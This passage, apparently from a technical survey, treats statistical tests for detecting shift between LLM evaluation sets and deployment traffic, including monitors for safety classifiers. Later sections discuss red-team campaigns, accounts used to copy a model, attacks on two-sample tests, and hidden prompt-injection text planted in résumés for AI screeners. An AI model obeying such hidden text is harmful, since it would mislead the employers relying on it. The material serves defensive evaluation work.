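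Traffic often breaks these conditions. Nixon and colleagues found daily and weekly cycles as well as long-term changes, so a long record is not stationary. Returning users create dependence that does not fade with distance, because a client that sends a steady share of the requests is as likely to have written a prompt 10,000 places later as the next one. The wild bootstrap therefore suits short bursts within a fairly stable period better than it suits returning users. Giving all of a user's prompts the same multiplier might deal with this dependence, but the 2014 proofs cover neither that version nor the ME statistic.

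## Identical distribution: users choose their inputs, and the mix changes

Premise 2 requires all prompts in the traffic to come from one distribution Q, even if a different, unrelated person sent each one. An evaluator also needs next month's prompts to come from Q. But users decide what to send, and their choices change for several reasons.

A context is a recorded circumstance of a prompt, such as its language, the time of day or the product it came through. The shares of these contexts change at night, in exam season or after a launch in a new country, which changes the mix of inputs even if people in each context behave as before. Behaviour within a context can also change, as when students who used to ask for essays start asking for job applications. Users also adapt to the system itself, dropping tasks it does badly and bringing more of those it does well.

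These changes need different remedies. When the mix changes, the evaluator can often reweight existing results. New behaviour within a context requires new evaluation items. The hardest change to handle is users adapting to a new model, because this begins only when they use it.

The topics people raise can change a lot. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of WildChat, found that writing often made up a third to a half of monthly conversations in 2023 and early 2024. In 2025, one category rose from 34% of conversations in January to 60% in June. Automated traffic may explain part of this, since most of WildChat's largest templates appear in spikes after September 2024. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports a similar shift in non-work conversations, from writing and technical help towards practical guidance and information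 seeking.

A trend in total traffic isn't enough to tell whether the mix of users changed or individual users did. In the Bing Copilot logs, Hicke and Tomlinson found that such trends came from differences between users who had started at different times, while individual users hardly changed. That is a changing mix, with the start date as the context. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) instead found change within individual users. Its participants each raised a wider range of topics over time, with a marked rise after the release of GPT-4o. The timing is consistent with users adapting to a better model, but other things also changed in those months.

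### Releasing a model changes its inputs

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of such feedback in *Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They describe the feedback with a distribution map D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss on an item Z, its performative risk is

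PR(θ) = E ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

This is the quantity a developer wants to know before release. But an evaluator who tests a new model θ′ on traffic collected under the old model θ estimates

DPR(θ, θ′) = E ℓ(Z; θ′), with Z drawn from D(θ).

Suppose translation makes up 1% of traffic because the old model does it badly. The new model fails on 10% of translations and 2% of everything else, so its failure rate on the old traffic is 2.1%. After release, users discover that it translates fairly well, and translation grows to 20% of traffic. The failure rate rises to 3.6%, although the model has not changed and the evaluator sampled the old traffic perfectly.

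If Q is the new model's traffic, no sample collected before the model's release comes from Q. A two-sample test can show at most that the evaluation set resembles D(θ), and the evaluator has to assume that D(θ′) is close to D(θ). Perdomo and colleagues formalize such an assumption by calling the map from θ to D(θ) ε-sensitive if the earth mover's distance between D(θ) and D(θ′), the least movement of probability that turns one into the other, is at most ε times the distance between the parameters. Such an assumption is hard to justify for language models, because a small change in parameters could make a model usable for a task that people had given up on. OpenAI's replay experiment found that changed inputs had a modest effect, but the two models it compared were similar.

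Perdomo and colleagues also define a performatively stable model, which is optimal for the data it induces. They prove that repeated retraining on the latest data converges to such a model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and ε is small enough. But *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that a stable model can have a higher risk than the best model when each is evaluated on the data it induces.

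Evaluation sets can also settle into a bad equilibrium. If a model answers so poorly in Portuguese that Portuguese speakers leave, the traffic will contain no Portuguese. It will then match an evaluation set that also contains none, and the developer will have no sign that anything is missing.

The theory assumes that the map D stays fixed, so the same model would receive the same distribution at any time of year. Exam seasons and news events violate this assumption. Assigning models to users at random can separate the model's effect from the effects of timing. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind, in which 2,059 people tried to reproduce a target image using one of three versions of an image generator, without knowing which they had. Any systematic difference between the groups' prompts must then come from the versions.

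A developer can do the same by releasing a model to a random 1% of users and comparing their prompts with everyone else's in the same weeks. The pilot also provides an early sample of the new traffic, but it will miss slower adaptation, such as other companies building products on the model.

### Comparing prompts within the same context

When the mix of known contexts changes, Cobb and Van Looveren propose testing whether deployment inputs differ from reference inputs within each context. In their example, a camera system has reference images from both day and night. A night-time batch can contain only wolves and owls without raising an alarm, but an owl in a daytime batch is a real change.

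Each prompt has an embedding s, a context c and a label z, which is 0 for the evaluation set and 1 for deployment. The null hypothesis is that s has the same distribution in both samples within each context c that occurs in deployment. The detector should ignore any change explained by a shift in the mix of contexts, respond to any other change, and give most weight to contexts common in deployment.

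In the three-type example, suppose half of the evaluation set comes from weekdays, with a 60/30/10 mix of coding, essay and medical prompts, and half comes from weekends, with a 30/50/20 mix. A batch of traffic from one weekend has the same 30/50/20 mix. The whole evaluation set has a 45/40/15 mix, so the ordinary MMD² between it and the batch is 0.028, and an ordinary test will reject with enough prompts. The MMD between the batch and the weekend half of the evaluation set is zero.

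The conditional statistic starts from the squared MMD within one context,

U(c) = ‖μ_P(·|c) − μ_Q(·|c)‖²,

where μ_P(·|c) and μ_Q(·|c) are the mean embeddings of the evaluation and deployment prompts with context c. The detector averages U(c) over a set of deployment contexts, for instance a randomly chosen quarter, which it holds out and does not use to estimate U.

With only two contexts, an analyst could compute U(c) from the prompts in each. But if the context is the exact time of day, hardly any two prompts share it, so Cobb and Van Looveren use a second kernel to measure how similar two contexts are. For each held-out context, they compute a weighted MMD in which prompts from similar contexts count most. The weights come from a regression of the embeddings on the contexts. They are lower where a sample has many prompts with similar contexts, so a busy hour in one sample does not distort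 the comparison.

### Why shuffling the labels fails here

An ordinary permutation test would break the link between source and context. Suppose the evaluation set has 95 weekday prompts and 5 weekend prompts, the traffic has 100 weekend prompts, and behaviour within each context is the same in both. The actual comparison is between 5 weekend prompts from the evaluation set and 100 from the traffic, so chance alone produces an average MMD² of about 0.10. Shuffling all 200 labels gives each source about half of the weekend prompts, which lowers the chance average to about 0.02. The original value therefore looks extreme only because the original samples were so unbalanced.

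Cobb and Van Looveren instead draw each new label at random using the propensity e(c), the probability that a prompt with context c comes from deployment. Here e(c) is 0 for weekdays and 100/105, or about 95%, for weekends. Every weekday prompt keeps its evaluation label, and on average five weekend prompts are labeled as evaluation. The simulated comparisons are then about as noisy as the real one, and the p-value is calculated from them as it is from shuffles. In practice a classifier has to estimate e(c) from the contexts and labels, and its errors affect the p-value.

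The method requires overlap, which here means that every context in deployment must also occur in the evaluation set, so e(c) must be below 1. It can't compare Portuguese prompts with an evaluation set that has none, and the test may not detect this problem. If e(c) is 1 for Portuguese, every simulated dataset keeps all the Portuguese prompts in deployment. They then affect the real and simulated statistics in much the same way, so the test won't reject because of them.

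The method also still assumes that prompts are independent once the analyst knows their contexts, so the earlier problems with repeat users remain.

### How the context-aware test performed

Cobb and Van Looveren compared their test with the ordinary MMD test and with a simpler remedy, which picks a subset of the reference data with roughly the same contexts as the deployment batch and runs an ordinary test on it. They tried all three in three settings:

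1. **A numerical context.** Each item was a number centred on its context. When the deployment contexts covered a slightly narrower range than the reference contexts, the ordinary test gave far too many false alarms. The context-aware test kept the intended rate, and the subset method nearly did. When the items really did change, the context-aware test had more power than the subset method at every sample size, especially when the deployment contexts fell into two separate clusters and the change affected one.
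2. **Hidden subpopulations.** The data came from two clusters whose proportions were free to change. A clustering model estimated each item's probability of belonging to one cluster, which served as its context. The context-aware test stayed calibrated, while the subset method's false-alarm rate got worse as the samples grew.
3. **Photographs from ImageNet.** The context was a classifier's prediction among six broad categories, and some deployment batches contained only a few of them. Again only the context-aware test stayed calibrated. When one or two categories had changed internally, it generally had more power than the ordinary MMD test. When three or more had changed, the two were about equal.

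The results on photographs show that a context-aware test can be more sensitive as well as more tolerant, because it compares inputs with similar contexts, which removes noise. None of the experiments used text, and the contexts had at most six dimensions. A prompt's language, country, product, time and user type together could divide the data much more finely.

### Learned locations after adjusting for context

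Cobb and Van Looveren's statistic is a single number, so it doesn't show where the remaining difference lies. In *Semiparametric Efficient Test for Interpretable Distributional Treatment Effects*, Zenati and Gretton (2026) use the learned locations of the ME test in comparisons that adjust for other variables. Their method, DR-ME, tests whether a treatment changes the distribution of an outcome when the people who received the treatment differ from those who did not.

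Let A be 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest, Y the outcome and X the variables to adjust for. The test first estimates two things: π(a|X), the probability that a person with variables X is in group a, and r_a(X), the average similarity of such a person's outcome to each location if they are in group a. With k_V(Y) as the list of similarities of Y to the J locations, the adjusted feature for group a is

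φ_a = r_a(X) + 1{A = a} / π(a|X) × (k_V(Y) − r_a(X)),

where 1{A = a} is 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else. The formula starts with a prediction for everyone. It then corrects the prediction with the errors observed in group a, which count for more where members of that group are rare. The difference φ₁ − φ₀ takes the place of the paired difference zᵢ in the ME test.

The feature is doubly robust, meaning its average is right if either π or r_a is right. If both are wrong, the bias is the average product of the relative error in π and the error in r_a. For example, if π is about 10% too low everywhere and r_a is 0.02 too low, the bias is about 0.002.

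The analyst splits the data into three parts, using the first to estimate π and r_a, the second to learn the locations, and the third to run the test. If there is no effect and the product of the errors in estimating π and r_a shrinks fast enough, the statistic on the third part follows χ²(J) in large samples, as in the ME test.

In simulations at the 5% level, versions that ignored X, used only one of the two estimates, or learned and tested on the same data all gave too many false alarms. Zenati and Gretton also compared ways of choosing two locations when the treatment added rare outcomes in two small regions:

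| Choice of locations | Power, 5 dimensions | Power, 25 dimensions | Power, 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness adjusted for noise | 94% | 76% | 66% |
| Raw witness | 13.5% | 38% | 50% |
| Random | 10% | 29.5% | 28% |

This is good evidence for adjusting the witness for noise, since the final test was the same in every row and the false-alarm rates were all close to 5%.

The image experiment used 28 × 28 scans of the retina. Zenati and Gretton added an artificial pattern resembling fluid to normal scans, so that the treated group contained rare, severe deviations. They matched the two groups' averages, so an image of the true mean difference was blank. The single learned location, drawn as an image, still highlighted the central region where the pattern appeared. This is one qualitative example with a planted difference, but it shows that a learned location can reveal a change that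 is not visible in the averages.

Zenati and Gretton do not apply DR-ME to evaluation sets and deployment traffic, but it could be extended to compare them. A prompt's source would replace the treatment, its embedding would replace the outcome, and its context would replace X. A learned location would then mark where prompts differ after adjustment for language, time and product. The evaluator would need to claim only that the difference remains between prompts from the same context, not that deployment causes it.

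The extension needs overlap in both directions, because DR-ME averages over the contexts of the two samples combined. If the evaluation set has no prompts in some language, π is zero for evaluation prompts in that language and the formula divides by zero. Software may still return a number, because an estimated π is rarely exactly zero and r_a will extrapolate from other languages. Having only a few evaluation prompts in the language hardly helps, because each gets a very large weight, as with reweighting. The evaluator should first count the prompts in each context, and report missing contexts as gaps instead of adjusting for them.

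### Adjusting away the mismatch that matters

A test that ignores changes in context will also miss changes that make the evaluation score wrong. Suppose English prompts make up 90% of the evaluation set but 40% of traffic, and the prompts within each language have the same distribution in the evaluation set and in traffic. A context-aware test with language as the context should find no difference. But if the system fails on 2% of English prompts and 10% of prompts in other languages, its failure rate is 2.8% on the evaluation set and 6.8% in traffic.

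Cobb and Van Looveren deliberately designed the method to ignore such changes, so that a model's owner would not receive alarms all night because it is dark. That makes sense for monitoring if the model's results in the dark are already known. But the mix affects whether a score carries over to deployment, so an evaluator should compare the share of each context as well as the prompts within it. The evaluator can safely ignore a change in a context's share only after measuring the score in that context and reweighting the total.

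An analyst can also abuse the choice of context. If the context is the prompt itself, no difference can remain. Topic comes close to this, since most new behaviour involves some change of topic. An analyst who picks the contexts after an alarm can probably find one that explains it away, so the analyst needs to fix the list in advance. The model can also affect the context. If a release makes students leave, adjusting for user type removes the effect that a study of the release should measure.

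### Testing every week

The mix keeps changing, so a single comparison soon goes out of date, and an evaluator might repeat the test each week. If the inputs did not really change, 52 independent tests at the 5% level would produce an average of 2.6 false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

Weekly tests are usually not independent, because they share the same reference sample. This lowers the chance of at least one false alarm, but false alarms then tend to come in runs, since an unusual reference sample can set off the test week after week. Evaluation sets often differ so much from traffic that a test comparing the two would reject every week. Comparing this week's traffic with an earlier sample of traffic is a better way to learn whether anything has changed.

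One correction is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests. This raises the threshold for λ at a single location from 3.84 to about 10.9, so the test misses more real changes. A year of testing also uses up the full 5%.

Collecting more data until a test rejects causes the same problem. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026) describes a drug trial that finds no significant effect with 100 participants and repeats the test with 200. The second result is invalid even if all the data are independent, because the 5% limit on false positives holds only for a sample size fixed in advance.

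### Tests by betting

A sequential test allows the analyst to check the result after every prompt and stop at any time. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021) construct one for two samples in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the samples differ. In round t, one evaluation prompt x_t and one traffic prompt y_t arrive, and the wealth K becomes

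K_t = K_(t−1) × [1 + b_t (g_t(x_t) − g_t(y_t))].

The function g_t, with values between −½ and ½, estimates the witness function, and b_t is the fraction of wealth at stake. The bettor must choose both using only earlier rounds. If P = Q and the prompts are i.i.d., x_t and y_t are interchangeable, so the expected gain is zero whatever the bettor chooses. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. At the 5% level, the analyst reports a difference when the wealth reaches 20, and the probability of a false report is at most 5% however often the analyst checks.

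Suppose coding makes up 60% of the evaluation set and 30% of traffic, g is ½ for coding prompts and −½ for others, and the bettor always stakes half of its wealth. The wealth grows by half in the 42% of rounds where only the evaluation prompt is about coding, and halves in the 12% where only the traffic prompt is about coding. Otherwise it stays the same. The logarithm of the wealth rises by 0.087 per round on average, so the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 34 rounds. A real bettor needs more rounds because it has to learn g first.

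In the kernel version, the expected waiting time grows roughly with 1/MMD², so halving the MMD makes the wait about four times as long. The analyst doesn't need to know the MMD beforehand, because the test continues until the evidence is sufficient. But each round uses up a new evaluation prompt, so a set of 500 prompts allows only 500 rounds.

Xu and colleagues improve the choice of stake. Earlier strategies set it from the results of all past rounds, including early ones when g was still poor. The new strategy leaves out each past pair in turn, re-estimates g from the others and checks how it would have done on the missing pair. This gives a better estimate of how the current g will perform, and the tests had more power on various kernel problems. The strategy also relies on the data being i.i.d., since it treats every order of the past pairs as equally likely.

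Shekhar and Ramdas extend the test to distributions that change over time. The bet stays fair if x_t and y_t come from the same distribution in each round, even if that distribution changes between rounds. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) offers a similar test that bets on a classifier's predictions, for data such as images where a good kernel is hard to choose. The extension suits the random pilot release, where both groups of users go through the same exam season. It does not help when traffic changes but the evaluation set stays fixed. Repeat users also remain a problem, because if a user's last prompt predicts the next one, the bettor can profit even when P = Q.

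### Conformal martingales

If the question is only whether a stream of traffic has changed, the analyst can bet on the stream alone. Conformal test martingales do this by testing whether the items are exchangeable. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) explain the procedure in *WATCH*, a method for monitoring AI systems:

1. Give each new item a score for how strange it is.
2. Compute its p-value, the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as high, with ties broken at random.
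3. Multiply the wealth by a betting function of the p-value, such as 1.5 − p, whose average over the range from 0 to 1 is 1.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches a threshold c.

If the items are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform, and the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 1/c. With the betting function above, a strange item with p = 0.1 raises the wealth by 40%, and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 lowers it by 40%.

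An ordinary conformal martingale doesn't distinguish exam season from any other change. Prinster and colleagues therefore add weights that adapt to mild shifts in the inputs. In their example of a model that predicts sepsis, the weighted version raises no alarm when the patients shift towards young adults, whom the training data cover well, but it does when they shift to much older patients or when a new microbe changes the risk at a given age. It uses the true outcomes as well as the inputs, and true outcomes are rarely available for chatbot prompts.

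A conformal martingale can also detect a change very late. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that the delay can grow in proportion to how long the stream ran before the change. One of its simulations uses the betting function 0.15p^(−0.85), with which the wealth typically falls by about 65% with each item before the change, and the bettor has to win all of that back. The paper's method avoids this by starting a new bet at every item and combining the results. At the latest change point in the simulation, the standard method took about 350 times as long as the new one to detect the change.

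They also distinguish guarantees that limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm from guarantees that set a minimum for the average time until a false alarm, under which one will eventually occur. Independent weekly tests at the 5% level give a false alarm every 20 weeks on average, which a team may tolerate if checking an alarm takes little effort.

The choice of score limits what a conformal martingale can detect. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that even with the best possible score for the original distribution, a drastic change can leave the p-values uniform, so the martingale's wealth never grows.

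### A test on deployed safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tried several of these monitors on four classifiers that score how likely a prompt is to be harmful. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 mostly harmful ones from a different source. The main monitor compared the last 100 or 200 scores with an initial set, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, or KS, statistic).

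In 86.8% of 800 runs, the KS monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. It raised an alarm in every run, so the other 13.2% failed because of false alarms, not missed changes. With the shorter window, it detected the change after about 40 prompts on average. Leong cautions that going from harmless to mostly harmful prompts is a large, constructed change, and that the experiment doesn't measure any loss of accuracy.

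A more realistic test used only harmless prompts, but from five sources, including creative writing and code. The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% because it flagged the new mix as a change. After Leong reset the threshold using representative mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%. The new threshold works while that mix stays representative, but a new product or country would require another reset.

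In a smaller comparison, the betting test detected all 120 changes and gave no false alarms on 40 unchanged streams. But with the same reference data, the KS monitor detected changes faster, after 27.5 prompts on average compared with 35.7 for the betting test. The betting test also requires the true average score of ordinary traffic, which Leong had to estimate from 500 prompts. In simulations, using an estimate instead of the true average raised the test's false-alarm rate from at most 0.8% to between 1.0% and 4.5%, depending on the classifier.

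Gradual changes are harder to detect. In a simulation where a fixed share of traffic changed, the KS monitor reached 80% power only when that share was at least 20%. CUSUM, an older method that adds up small deviations over time, reached 80% power at a share of 4%, after about 930 prompts. But CUSUM's results on mixed harmless traffic conflict. Its false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another. Leong could not reconcile the two results and does not claim that CUSUM is robust to a changing mix.

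## Inputs shaped by an adversary

Leong assembled the streams of harmful prompts in advance, so no prompt depended on an earlier reply. A real attacker reads the refusal, rewords the request and tries again, so later prompts depend on the system's replies.

Attackers also react to changes in the system much faster than ordinary users. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model Claude. One of them switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A sample of last month's attacks can therefore be out of date by the time an evaluator reads it.

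The third difference from drift is the size of the shift. Exam season shifts the average prompt because many students change their behaviour together. One attacker among a million users hardly shifts any average but may cause most of the serious harm.

### One campaign is one trial

Grouping prompts by user does not fully correct for this dependence, because one attacker can use many accounts. Treating those 24,000 accounts as separate groups would count a few coordinated operations as thousands of independent people. Lee argues that a single request carries almost no information about intent, since a prompt that triggers a safety filter could come from a curious researcher, a typing error or the first probe of an attack. In Lee's simulation of attack traffic, each session therefore depends on the user's earlier sessions and on the state of the account's campaign.

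*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the same reasoning to the evaluators' own attacks. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. An independent repetition has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

The conclusion depends heavily on whether the unit of analysis is the prompt or the campaign. Suppose five experts each send 100 probes and none gets a harmful answer. If the probes are treated as 500 independent prompts, the failure rate per prompt is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. If each expert's probes are treated as one campaign, the upper bound on the share of campaigns that would succeed is about 45% at the same confidence level. The campaign bound is the valid one, and it is also closer to what the evaluator wants to know, because an attacker needs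 only one success per campaign.

*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measured how dependence between images affects the kernel two-sample test, using images that an attacker had altered slightly to fool a classifier. One collection contained four altered versions of each original. When both samples came from the same collection of altered images, the ordinary test reported a difference more often than its 5% level allows, and the wild bootstrap restored the intended rate.

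They also found that an MMD test with a plain Gaussian kernel failed to distinguish altered images from natural ones, but succeeded with a learned kernel applied to features from an image classifier. Those features probably helped because the attacks were built to disturb networks of that kind. Attacks on a language model are not built to disturb a general text encoder, so an attack could change the model's behaviour drastically while barely changing the prompt's embedding.

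### How many prompts it takes to detect a small hostile share

Suppose a share ε of traffic is hostile, the hostile prompts form a tight cluster, and the evaluation set contains none of them. The best case for the ME test is a single location exactly on the cluster, with a kernel that gives hostile prompts a similarity of 1 and all others 0. The gap μ then has size ε and the variance σ² is ε(1 − ε), so

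μ²/σ² = ε²/(ε(1 − ε)) ≈ ε.

For 80% power at the 5% level, nμ²/σ² has to be about (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.85. The threshold is 1.96 standard errors, and an expected result another 0.84 standard errors higher puts 80% of results above it. The test therefore needs about 7.85/ε items per sample, or 7,850 if one prompt in a thousand is hostile.

A broader location also responds to ordinary prompts, which adds noise. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the gap is still ε, the test needs 7.85 × 0.09/ε² items, or about 700,000 at the same hostile share. This number now grows as 1/ε², so detecting attacks that are ten times rarer takes a hundred times as much data.

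| Hostile share of traffic | Test items per sample, location on the cluster | Test items per sample, broad location | Chance that 1,000 training items include no hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 785 | 7,000 | below 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 7,850 | 700,000 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 78,500 | 70 million | 90% |

These figures are calculated from the formula for λ, not measured on real attacks. They are optimistic because they assume that the location is already in the right place, whereas the analyst has to learn it from the training half. With a hostile share of 0.1%, 1,000 training items contain no hostile prompt 37% of the time and exactly one another 37% of the time. A single hostile prompt hardly helps, because a narrow location that matches k traffic prompts and no evaluation prompts has a λ of about k. A lone hostile prompt therefore scores about 1, as does any harmless prompt that resembles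 nothing else. The training half probably needs ten or more hostile prompts before they stand out, which means 10,000 items on top of the 7,850 for the test.

The constant γ, which keeps the calculation of λ stable, can also outweigh a variance this small. At a hostile share of 0.1%, a γ of 0.01 is ten times the variance. With 7,850 test items, about eight traffic prompts should be hostile, but λ would exceed its threshold only if at least 20 were.

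The χ² threshold is too lenient with so few events. Without γ, λ passes 3.84 once the traffic sample contains four hostile prompts and the evaluation sample none. But if a type of prompt is equally common in both distributions and four examples turn up, all four will fall in the same sample one time in eight. A permutation test requires six hostile prompts, and a sample of 7,850 traffic prompts will contain at least six about 80% of the time.

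All of this assumes the hostile prompts come from separate campaigns. If one attacker wrote all eight, they count as roughly one piece of evidence, and a λ corrected for grouping would be near 1.

Few evaluation sets have 7,850 items, and as with type B, more traffic cannot make up for a small evaluation set. Even a random sample of 500 prompts from the traffic would include no attacks 61% of the time.

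### What share of real inputs is hostile

Published figures for the hostile share are rare. Lee makes an informed guess that between 0.01% and 5% of requests to a language model are hostile, reasoning that payment and identity checks keep out most of the automated abuse found on the open web. Across that range, the best-case requirement runs from about 160 test items to 78,500.

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for hidden text meant to influence a language model, such as white letters on a white page. They found it in about 1% of the résumés. That share rose sharply in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number of such résumés kept growing because more people applied.

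At 1%, the table suggests that 785 test items would be enough, but this assumes the manipulated résumés form a cluster. In an ordinary text embedding they probably would not, because a few hidden words change little in a long document. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason general-purpose detectors did poorly on their data. Their own detectors target the concealment itself. One flags tiny or camouflaged text and uses a language model to judge whether it is an attempt at manipulation, and the other compares the page as a person would see it with the text that software extracts. An evaluator could easily locate the difference by using the amount of invisible text as a named feature in a two-sample test, but would have to think of that feature first.

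Filtering traffic before the test can also raise the share of attacks. Suppose a safety classifier flags 1% of traffic and catches 80% of attacks. If attacks make up 0.1% of all traffic, they make up 8% of flagged traffic, and about 100 flagged test items per sample would be enough in the best case. The analyst has to apply the same filter to the evaluation set, and the comparison will miss every attack that the classifier misses. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest oversampling replayed conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimated rates for the oversampling.

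### Tests that tolerate corrupted prompts

Attackers can also complicate a comparison of ordinary inputs, since a burst of strange prompts could make traffic look different from the evaluation set even if normal use has not changed. They can target the two-sample test itself. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates attacks on several kinds of test, including the ME test, and a defence that trains the kernel to withstand them.

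Schrab and Kim (2024), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays within its limit even if an adversary chooses up to r prompts across the two samples and replaces them with anything, where r is a number the analyst sets. This guarantee is stronger than robustness to random contamination, where a fixed share of items comes from another distribution and nobody chooses which items to replace.

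The method changes only the threshold of the permutation test:

1. Work out Δ, the most that one replaced prompt can change the statistic. For the MMD with a kernel between 0 and 1, and n prompts in the smaller sample, Δ is at most √2/n.
2. Shuffle the labels as usual and find the ordinary threshold.
3. Add 2rΔ to it. One rΔ covers the change in the real statistic and the other the change in the shuffled values.

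In the example with three types of prompt, the MMD between the evaluation set and traffic is 0.33. With 1,000 prompts in each sample, the ordinary threshold is about 0.055. Allowing for ten corrupted prompts raises the threshold to 0.083, and the test still detects the difference almost every time. Allowing for 100 raises it to 0.34, and the test detects the difference only about half the time.

Schrab and Kim prove that the smallest MMD their test reliably detects is proportional to 1/√n or r/n, whichever is larger, and that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Protecting against r corrupted prompts therefore reduces the test's sensitivity only a little while r is below roughly √n. This limit becomes a smaller share of the sample as n grows, falling from about 100 in 10,000 prompts (1%) to about 1,000 in a million (0.1%).

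The text experiment compared two samples of 1,000 film reviews, after replacing some in one sample with random word counts. The ordinary MMD test rejected every time once some reviews were corrupted. The robust test kept its false alarm rate below 5% as long as no more than the chosen number r of reviews were corrupted. Its rejection rate then rose quickly to 100% at some higher number of corruptions, occasionally much higher than r. Because the replacements looked nothing like reviews, the experiment shows that the guarantee holds under crude corruption, but not how the test behaves when the replacements read like ordinary text.

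This test is unsuitable for finding attacks because it is designed to ignore them. With r set to 10 and 1,000 prompts per sample, an attack that makes up 1% of traffic cannot by itself push the rejection rate above 5%. The test suits an evaluator who wants to detect changes in normal use despite interference from attackers. It also requires a limit on the number of hostile prompts, but attackers partly control that number on an open service. One campaign can send thousands, so r is hard to justify without limits on how much each account can send. The uncorrupted prompts must still be exchangeable, and repeat users violate that condition even without an attack.

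Nafshi and Makar (2023), in *Partial identification of kernel based two sample tests with mismeasured data*, address a related problem, in which some items from one distribution are wrongly grouped with the other. This could happen if a developer's own test prompts ended up in the deployment logs. They calculate upper and lower bounds on the true MMD for an assumed share of misplaced items, and the evaluator learns more from these bounds than from a single verdict. Liu and Briol (2024) study the related problem of comparing data with a fixed model. They show that existing kernel tests are not robust, and propose testing whether the data could come from a mild perturbation of the model.

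### Should an adversarial evaluation set resemble traffic?

Kernel tests show clear differences between ordinary queries and the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench. These differences are a fault if the benchmarks are used for average-case evaluation, which estimates how often the system fails on the inputs it will receive. They are not necessarily a fault in worst-case evaluation, which tests whether an attacker can find any input on which the system is likely to fail.

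The argument for making evaluation inputs resemble deployment inputs is that only representative inputs can be used to estimate how often a model fails in deployment. A developer deciding between two models wants to know which will do more harm in use, and testing them on the worst prompts anyone could write doesn't show that. In OpenAI's study, replayed traffic predicted the direction of large changes much better than prompts selected for difficulty. Most failures also happen to people who are not attacking the model, such as a user who asks for a web search and gets an invented result.

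The case against is that attackers do not sample from Q. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is an attack and 1% of attacks succeed. A perfectly representative sample of traffic would show one successful attack per 100,000 prompts. If someone then finds and shares a wording that works 90% of the time, the rate rises to 90 per 100,000, even though the model and the frequency of attacks have not changed. A representative sample taken earlier could not be used to predict this increase, for the same reason that an evaluation with no observed failures cannot rule out failures in a region it rarely samples.

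Replaying a conversation with a single new response cannot show what the user would have done next, which is a particular weakness when the user is an attacker. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That result is reasonable for ordinary conversations but may not hold for attackers, because their next message depends most on the reply. The researchers regard traditional stress tests as crucial for rare, severe failures. They add that old prompts may never trigger the failures that a new model's new abilities make possible.

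In worst-case search, a high success rate can mean very little. Kaur shows this by comparing how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models and against acceptably safe ones. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, since (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence if each prompt elicited harm from an unsafe model once in 1,000 attempts and from a safe model half as often. But if the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5.

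These rates are illustrative. To measure the first, an evaluator has to run the campaign against a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. Without that result, "our experts failed to break the model" could mean either that the model is safe or that the experts are unskilled.

The two questions therefore need separate evaluation sets and separate comparisons. A set for estimating rates should resemble all traffic, while an adversarial set should cover both the attacks people make and attacks nobody has tried yet. A two-sample test between an adversarial set and a sample of real attacks is useful only for finding what the evaluation set is missing, which the witness function shows as regions where real attacks predominate. A rejection alone is no cause for concern, because it may come from regions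 where the evaluation set predominates, and there the evaluators may be ahead of the attackers.

More than 90% of the hidden passages in the résumés contained no instruction to the model. In these, applicants listed skills or invented experience, hoping the software would match more keywords. A benchmark built only from hidden commands would have covered less than a tenth of the hidden passages.

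### The shortage of real attack data

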